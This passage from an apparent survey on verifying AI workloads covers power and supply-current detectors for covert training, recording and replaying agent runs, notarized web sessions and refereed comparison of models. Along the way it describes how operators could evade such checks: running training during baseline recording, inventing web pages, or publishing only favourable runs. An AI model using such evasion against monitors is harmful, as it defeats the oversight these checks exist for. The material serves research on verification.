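Power use can also provide evidence, because every operation takes energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter could not rule out, as a multiple of the most work the machine could do in its declared number format. Their measurements on A100 GPUs gave 1.16 in the worst case and 0.059 with every restriction they considered. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. Rerunning the declared work helps little unless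 inspectors can also observe the chip's operating point (its clock speed and voltage), and no method of doing so is ready for use. If these results carried over to a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to that of 590 GPUs at best and 11,600 at worst.

The pattern of a GPU's supply current reveals more about its workload than the total energy does. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one H200 GPU and fitted a detector only to recordings of declared work (inference and idling). The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training the operator had tried to disguise. It detected all 188 training episodes hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

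This is the most encouraging result so far on undeclared training, but it comes from one GPU, a small model and an operator that did not adapt to the detector. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if the observed rate held, 10,000 GPUs with one sensor each would set off more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. The detector can also fail without warning if the operator runs training while the inspectors record the declared work. It would probably miss undeclared inference, because that looks much like declared inference.

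Neither reruns nor sensors can cover hidden data centers. For these, Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Scher and Thiergart warn that progress in distributed training may let a country combine many small clusters for one large run, which makes it harder to decide which sites are too small to monitor.

### Agent runs with tools and live web pages

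An agent calls a model many times and acts on what its tools return. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, explain why a second run rarely repeats the first. The model's output may vary, the tools read outside data that has since changed, and retries and routing decisions alter the number of steps. Exact inference makes only the model's output repeatable.

Web pages are a particular problem because they change. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of a sample of web tasks for agents expired within one year. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 830 questions, replaces live search with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. An evaluator can give the same collection to the operator and the challenger. But a customer who asks about today's news needs the live web, so the operator has to record what the agent saw.

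*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that a stored list of replies is not enough if the agent sends different queries the second time. In an exact game, honest runs that receive the same replies always send the same queries, so the first mismatch shows where the parties diverge. If the game allows a tolerance, a near-tie between tokens can cause an honest rerun to send a different query, so the challenger has to follow the operator's recorded tokens instead of generating new ones.

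Even a complete list of replies can miss differences in a system's state. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) replayed the recorded code from 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 replays matched the originals in their printed outputs, database changes and test results. When the random number generator was also reset before every step, 68 matched. In four of the replays that didn't match under the declared settings, the outputs and test results agreed but the databases held different data. In another case, everything the paper checked agreed, but the same next command changed the database differently because the random number generators were in different states.

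| What to record | Why a rerun needs it |
|---|---|
| The full text of each model call, with its seed and settings | The challenger has to repeat the inference |
| Every tool call and its exact reply, in order | Web pages and databases change |
| Retries, failed calls and routing decisions | They alter the number of steps |
| The time, the state of the random number generator and a hash of any database the tools use | Matching outputs can hide different states |

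Recording the calls takes little time or storage. In a benchmark of six short simulated runs, Chawla and Koul's software took 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kB for each recorded call or decision. The software does not capture hidden state such as clocks and databases.

The operator could still invent a web page and put it in the record. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with notarized web sessions, which let others confirm what a site sent over an encrypted connection. A notarized call usually took less than three times as long as a direct one. The method shows which site sent the reply but not whether the reply is true.

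Grigor and colleagues say that authentication does not stop an operator from suppressing results or showing only the ones it likes. An operator could run a trading agent five times, each time with real market data and a valid record, and publish only the run that chose the trade it wanted. To prevent this, the customer would need to fix the seed and the start time, and treat a missing result as a failure.

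### Using a dispute to compare two models

The disputes described so far end with a check of arithmetic. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti and colleagues ask whether two competing provers can help a weak verifier judge which of two models is better. One prover is honest, but the verifier does not know which. The verifier can query the models but cannot see inside them, and finding the right answer to a query is expensive. In their example, the models predict how proteins interact, and checking one prediction takes a laboratory experiment.

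Only questions the models answer differently can show which model is better, and these may be rare. If the models disagree on one question in a million, a test of 1,000 random questions has about a 0.1% chance of including a disagreement. So the verifier asks the provers for a random sample of disagreements.

To make sure the sample is random, the verifier needs to know how the disagreements are spread over the list of all possible questions. One prover states the number of disagreements in the whole list and in each half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the other prover points to that half. They keep halving the list until one question remains, which the verifier checks directly. Refereed delegation uses the same bisection on an execution trace.

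Each prover then reports what it claims are the correct answers to the sampled questions. If the provers disagree, the verifier runs one experiment and relies on the prover that was right. The verifier then chooses the model with fewer errors in the sample.

For any ε greater than zero, the chosen model's error rate is very likely to be at most 1 + ε times that of the better model. If the better model is wrong on 1% of questions and ε is 0.1, the chosen one is wrong on at most 1.1%. The verifier looks up only one right answer and exchanges

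(1 + 1/ε²)·poly(d)

bits with the provers, where d is the length of a question in bits and poly(d) grows as a fixed power of d. If some errors are worse than others, the guarantee weakens to a factor of 3 + ε.

The provers do most of the computation. In general, their work grows exponentially with d, and Canetti and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions about hard problems, that no general method with this kind of guarantee can avoid this growth. There are about a million possible 20-bit questions, which a computer can easily go through. A 100-token prompt has about 1,700 bits, so there are far too many possible prompts to go through.

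The method becomes practical for language models if the verifier accepts a weaker guarantee that allows a fixed extra error of η. The provers then only have to run both models on about (1 + 1/ε²)/η random questions and find the right answers to about 1 + 1/ε² of them. With ε at 0.1 and η at 1 percentage point, that is roughly 10,000 questions and 100 right answers, ignoring constant factors. At these values, if the better model is wrong on 1% of questions, the chosen model is wrong on at most 2.1%. Two rival companies could act as the provers, and the evaluator would have to check only one disputed item.

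A referee can rule on more than arithmetic, as long as it can look up or measure the right answer to each question. For example, an experiment can settle how two proteins interact. To compare two models' safety in this way, the parties would first have to agree on what counts as an error and which situations to test.
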